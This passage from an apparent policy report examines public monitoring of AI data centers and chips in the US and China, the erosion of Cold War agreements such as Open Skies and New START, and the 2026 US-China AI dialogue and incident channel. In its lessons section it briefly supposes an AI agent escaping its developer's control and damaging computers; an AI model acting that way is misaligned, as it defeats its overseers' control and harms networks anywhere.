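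Coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of 13 large American sites. The current version, Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, has 96, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch estimates that this is 46 percent of the world's AI compute as of 3 December 2026, but its 90 percent confidence interval runs from 30 to 79 percent because the world total is much less certain than the capacity Epoch has found.

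The biggest gap in public monitoring is China. When the database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using other Epoch data, puts China's share of AI compute at about 11 percent by power. If Chinese sites were of average size, that share would correspond to about nine of the 86.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much analysts can have to infer about a single Chinese site. To judge whether buildings in this Inner Mongolian complex were running, they looked for the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images, water vapor over the cooling towers, and parked cars. A local government notice helped them estimate when the next building would open. They put the site at 170 megawatts, with computing power equal to that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though the types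 of chips at the site are also an estimate.

Ownership can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a larger site in the same region and lists the chips as "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Reports of a one-gigawatt data center for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek rely on unnamed people familiar with the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

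### What a gigawatt can compute

Suppose satellite images and permits show that a data center has one gigawatt of power for its computers. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so the site could run about 710,000 of them. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site could perform

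710,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations (FLOP).

Newer chips raise the figure. The largest site by compute in Epoch's database is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 946 megawatts and 1.112 million H100-equivalents. Epoch counts operations on 8-bit numbers, a less precise format that it believes most frontier training runs now use, and an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ of those a second. With the other assumptions unchanged, Colossus 2 could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, roughly three times the first estimate. The number format accounts for a factor of two, and better chips for the rest. If the compute estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be between about 5 × 10²⁷ and 11 × 10²⁷.

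This is the most the site could do in 100 days at 40 percent efficiency if every chip worked on one training run the whole time. The company might instead use most of the chips to answer customers' questions or to train fifty small models, and the building would look the same from above. The figure also doesn't limit the size of a model, because a company could train for longer or link several sites.

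The ceiling would be far too high to help with an agreement that limited training runs. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could exceed an illustrative limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours, and Horinger could exceed it in 18 days. Epoch's account of Horinger covers almost three years but draws on only seven high-resolution images. Public monitoring would be more useful for an agreement that limited the size of data centers, which take months or years to build.

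### Following the chips

Another approach is to count the chips. In January 2026 Epoch published a database of AI chip sales that put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A second database, on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, uses customs and domestic production data to estimate which countries the chips are in. Neither kind of record shows which building a chip ended up in or what it computes there.

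Export policy can quickly change how much AI computing power China has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in a single year would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An analyst who knew Huawei's output perfectly but missed those deliveries would badly underestimate China's capacity.

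Smuggled chips are even harder to count. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents from Xinjiang about data center projects. Investigators can use such references to decide where to look, but not to count chips. It is easier to put bounds on what smuggling could achieve. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's 2028 domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

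That may reassure Washington about the overall balance, but it can't rule out one hidden cluster. A site the size of Horinger would hold about half a percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents, too little to notice in totals based on analysts' estimates.

Governments can supplement public monitoring with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and interception. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, urged US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI compute unilaterally. It also recommended building verification technology and preparing verification measures with China, so it evidently did not expect spying to be enough.

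### What public monitoring could replace, and for whom

Of the four levels of AI transparency, declarations are the one that public monitoring comes closest to replacing. Analysts can use it to locate many large data centers and estimate their capacity, but not to list the training runs inside them. It might be more useful as a check on declarations, since a government would need to explain why it had left out a large site that analysts had found. Public monitoring can't replace incident notices or inspections, because both concern what happens inside data centers. It also can't replace open research, which becomes public only when developers publish it.

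Public monitoring also exposes the United States more than China. American data centers can be traced through online permits, tax agreements and company reports, and Elon Musk has posted about the Colossus sites on X. Chinese sites have fewer public records, and even their substations are often inside buildings. Epoch started with American sites, which may explain some of the imbalance, but probably not all of it.

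Washington has more influence over commercial satellite imagery. Epoch buys images from vendors including Vantor and Airbus, so another request from Washington like the one in April 2026 could leave the public much less able to see AI construction. Beijing could still get images from Chinese suppliers.

This makes a bargain over declarations harder to strike. Beijing can already find much of what an American declaration would contain in public records, while Washington would learn a good deal from a Chinese one.

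## How confidence-building agreements erode, and what that means for AI

Even if the United States and China reached an agreement on AI declarations, it could stop working long before either country left it. Erosion here means that an agreement loses its function while still in force. It differs from redundancy, where members can get the same benefits elsewhere, and from formal exit. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is an extreme case. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 but remained a party until it formally withdrew in 2023.

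When the United States gave notice in 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, members could still fly over most of Russia. But a decade of quarrels had made the treaty easier to abandon.

### How Open Skies wore down

The longest dispute was about Georgia. In 2008 Russia recognized the independence of South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway Georgian regions. In 2010 it began refusing observation flights along their borders, citing the treaty's ban on flights within ten kilometers of a border with a non-member, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Closing the Open Skies* (2021). Most members considered the regions part of Georgia, a treaty member, so they thought the rule did not apply. Georgia suspended Russia's right to fly over its territory in April 2012.

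Neither side could easily give way, because allowing the flights would have meant conceding something about who owned the regions. Members also had to jointly agree on each year's flights. Diplomats worked around the dispute for several years but failed to in late 2017, which Bell and Wier attribute to apparent neglect by the United States and its partners. A disagreement over a ten-kilometer strip of land then stopped the regular flights of 34 states for all of 2018. This is linkage, in which a dispute blocks an agreement that was never meant to settle it.

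Retaliation damaged the Open Skies Treaty in the dispute over Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish aircraft zigzagged across the exclave on an unusually long route. Russia said such flights endangered civilian air traffic and limited them to 500 kilometers, a restriction not found in the treaty. Kaliningrad is about 200 kilometers across, so an aircraft could make only two or three passes. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and parts of Alaska, which left both countries able to see less than before. Russia added the American restrictions to its complaints, which already included slow visas and altitude limits.

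The dispute could have ended without retaliation. The treaty's commission in Vienna had settled earlier ones over altitude limits above Chechnya and flights during major public events.

Support within the United States was weakening too. The Senate had approved the treaty in the 1990s without an opposing vote. According to Bell and Wier, Congress began in 2014 to require 30 days' notice, later 90, before the government could approve new Russian aircraft or sensors. In 2018 it passed restrictions that all but forced the United States to oppose infrared and radar sensors, which the treaty expressly permits. That September the Trump administration blocked approval of a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then relented.

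Congress also delayed the replacement of America's aging aircraft by making the money conditional on retaliation against Russia, though it appropriated funds a month later. On one mission over Russia in 2016, an equipment failure forced the crew to land, and a cabin fire forced them to land again when they tried to leave. In 2017 the United States could not complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia. It may have lost more pictures that year because of problems with its own aircraft than because of the Russian restrictions.

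In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, accusing Russia of violating it "flagrantly and continuously." The withdrawal took effect six months later, after Joe Biden won the presidential election but before he took office. Biden had opposed the withdrawal, but in March 2021 his State Department told US partners that rejoining would send Russia the "wrong message." Days later the Air Force confirmed that it would send both observation aircraft to a storage yard in Arizona.

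Russia still had reasons to stay. Only 14 percent of its flights had been over the United States, and it could keep photographing American bases in Europe. But America's allies could also keep flying over Russia and pass the images to the United States, which no longer accepted Russian flights. The remaining members were already committed not to share images with outsiders, but Russia could not check whether they complied, so it asked them to restate the commitment. They refused. Russia began withdrawing in January 2021, offered to stop if the United States signaled that it would return, and left on 18 December.

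### Rivalry or design faults

One explanation is that rivalry destroyed the treaty, and its rules were only what the members happened to quarrel over. On this view, no wording could have saved the treaty from Russia's conflicts with Georgia and Ukraine, or from an American president who disliked arms control. The alternative is that specific design faults destroyed it. The treaty had no procedure for flying near a disputed border without taking sides. Its yearly schedule needed every member's consent, so one quarrel could hold up all the others.

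The flights since 2021 are evidence against the second explanation. The remaining 32 parties still fly under the same rules, so the faults were not enough by themselves to end the treaty. But the treaty is now much less useful. Even before the two exits, NATO members did not use their quotas to observe one another. The treaty no longer lets the remaining parties observe Russia, though they can still watch for trouble in places such as Bosnia and Herzegovina.

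The conventional forces treaty fits both explanations. NATO members refused to ratify an updated version until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, which is another example of linkage. The original treaty also set ceilings for two alliances, one of which dissolved before the treaty entered into force.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, is the best evidence that rivalry can end even a well-designed agreement. It had detailed rules for inspections and data exchange. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, so keeping the limits in force would have required a new agreement. President Trump wants one that includes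 China, but The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has little reason to accept limits. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a counterexample. The American and Soviet navies agreed to stop dangerous maneuvers and mock attacks against each other's ships, and to meet every year to review complaints. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the agreement was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. It has outlasted far more ambitious agreements between the two rivals, though it has not prevented every dangerous encounter. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea.

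Either government could have ended the Incidents at Sea Agreement with six months' notice, the same period as in Open Skies, so a stricter exit clause doesn't explain its survival. A better explanation is that it requires very little. Complying reveals no secrets, and a navy that ignored the agreement would endanger its own sailors. Rivalry gives governments a motive to withhold cooperation, but an agreement's design determines how much they can withhold and what they lose by doing so.

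### What the Uppsala scores measure

In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. They did this during a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026. The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2.0. Automatic inspections and coverage of the different phases of a weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of inspectors and provisions on national technical means have lower weights.

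Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Open Skies scored above the average for the high-risk group, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored about half as high. Miars and colleagues think the political conditions during the negotiations explain these outliers better than the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

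That is plausible, but none of the six variables measures politics, so the scores can't test it. The scores also depend on the chosen weights and describe what an agreement provides for, which may differ from what its members do. New START's score is the same for the years when nobody inspected anything. Set beside what later happened to the agreements, the scores give no sign that stronger verification makes an agreement last:

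| Agreement | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009, replaced by New START |
| New START | 56.84 | Expired in 2026 without a successor |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 | In force without the United States and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force |
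| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force |

START I expired after running its full term, so its end wasn't a failure. The agreements at the bottom may have lasted partly because governments find so little in them to object to. Still, a government that wants an AI agreement to be both strictly verified and long-lived shouldn't assume that strict verification will make it last.

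### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The United States and China have already lost one AI channel. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, then held no official AI talks for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the channel collapsed after the change of US administration mainly because the generalist diplomats and White House officials who ran it had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a different problem, which was that American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Both accounts suggest that no agency on either side had enough at stake to keep the talks going.

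The replacement came out of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange in or by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) nearly match, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

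Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and they have no verification or enforcement. Open Skies was also a confidence-building measure, but it gave its members a legal right to look and a quota of flights, so a member could count the flights it had lost. The AI channel has no equivalent quota, so it could fall out of use without either government breaking a rule.

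Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel, had said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that after the meeting he announced that the two presidents had agreed on the principle that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

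*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the principle would work. It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place or whether the incident channel is running.

### Which lessons transfer

Rules on sharing information with allies would matter for AI, but they should depend on how sensitive the information is. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control could damage computers anywhere, so both governments would probably want to pass on a warning. Information from China about where its AI chips are would be more sensitive. Washington could use it to find gaps in its export controls and ask allies to close them, and Beijing would then be helping to enforce restrictions on itself. An agreement would need to limit both who may see the data and what the recipient may do with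 it, including after one side has left. Since neither side could easily check that the other was following these limits, collecting less data would be safer.

Careful drafting can help keep territorial disputes out of an AI agreement. If the agreement required each government to declare the data centers on its territory, negotiators would have to decide who declares Taiwan's. They could instead list facilities by name and add a clause stating that nothing in the agreement affects any territorial claim. Such a clause might have helped with the Open Skies dispute over flights near Abkhazia.

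However an agreement is drafted, a government can still suspend talks to punish its rival. China declined to follow up on nuclear arms talks held in November 2023 because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, and Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend copying the two countries' military maritime talks, with regular meetings, a narrow scope and practical value for both sides. Those talks are a sensible model, but China suspended them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

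Trade is harder to keep out, because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations and Bessent is central to both. SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) credits the stronger presence of trade officials and companies with allowing the summits to address more concrete AI mechanisms. But their presence also makes the dialogue easy to withhold in a trade dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, though the meeting still went ahead. It would be sensible to have trade officials negotiate the arrangement and technical staff with no role in trade run the channel.

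With no treaty to leave, either government could abandon an AI channel by no longer answering. Regular test messages would make that visible, as they do on the Washington–Moscow hotline, which operators have traditionally tested every hour. It also helps to preserve the ability to return. Once the Air Force had retired its two Open Skies aircraft, rejoining the treaty would have required new ones as well as a political decision. An AI channel needs far less equipment, but it needs experts who know their counterparts, and a new administration can dismiss them in a day.

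A delay like the ten years between the signing of Open Skies and its entry into force would ruin an AI agreement with technical limits. An agreement signed in 2016 would have predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The September arrangement avoided the delay because it needed no ratification, but that also makes it easy for the next president to drop. An agreement that starts quickly need not be short-lived, since the Incidents at Sea Agreement took effect the day it was signed and has lasted. Negotiators of an AI agreement could put the lasting duties in a short main text and the compute thresholds in an annex with fixed review dates.

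### What the Cold War rivals kept

A strong argument against this pessimism is that fear of a rival's AI is a reason to expect agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile as the United States and China are now, and their rivalry produced the hotline, the naval agreement and the first nuclear inspections. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues reviewed 128 agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and concluded that the most durable verification regimes came about when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of knowing about it.

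The reply is right that rivalry doesn't rule out lasting measures, but some of them lasted because they required no sacrifice. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Russia and the other recognized nuclear powers reaffirmed the sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated it in their joint statement in Shenzhen. Tefera and colleagues also found that nearly 40 percent of the agreements they studied had no oversight, and that the 2000s produced no new ones with independent verification.

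The naval agreement is more encouraging because it changed what ships did, and both navies had their own reasons to keep it. An AI incident channel could work the same way if each government expected the warnings to protect its own networks. Declarations and inspections would lack that advantage because they would mainly benefit the other side. Even the channel has not yet gone through a serious dispute. The trade truce between the United States and China expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).
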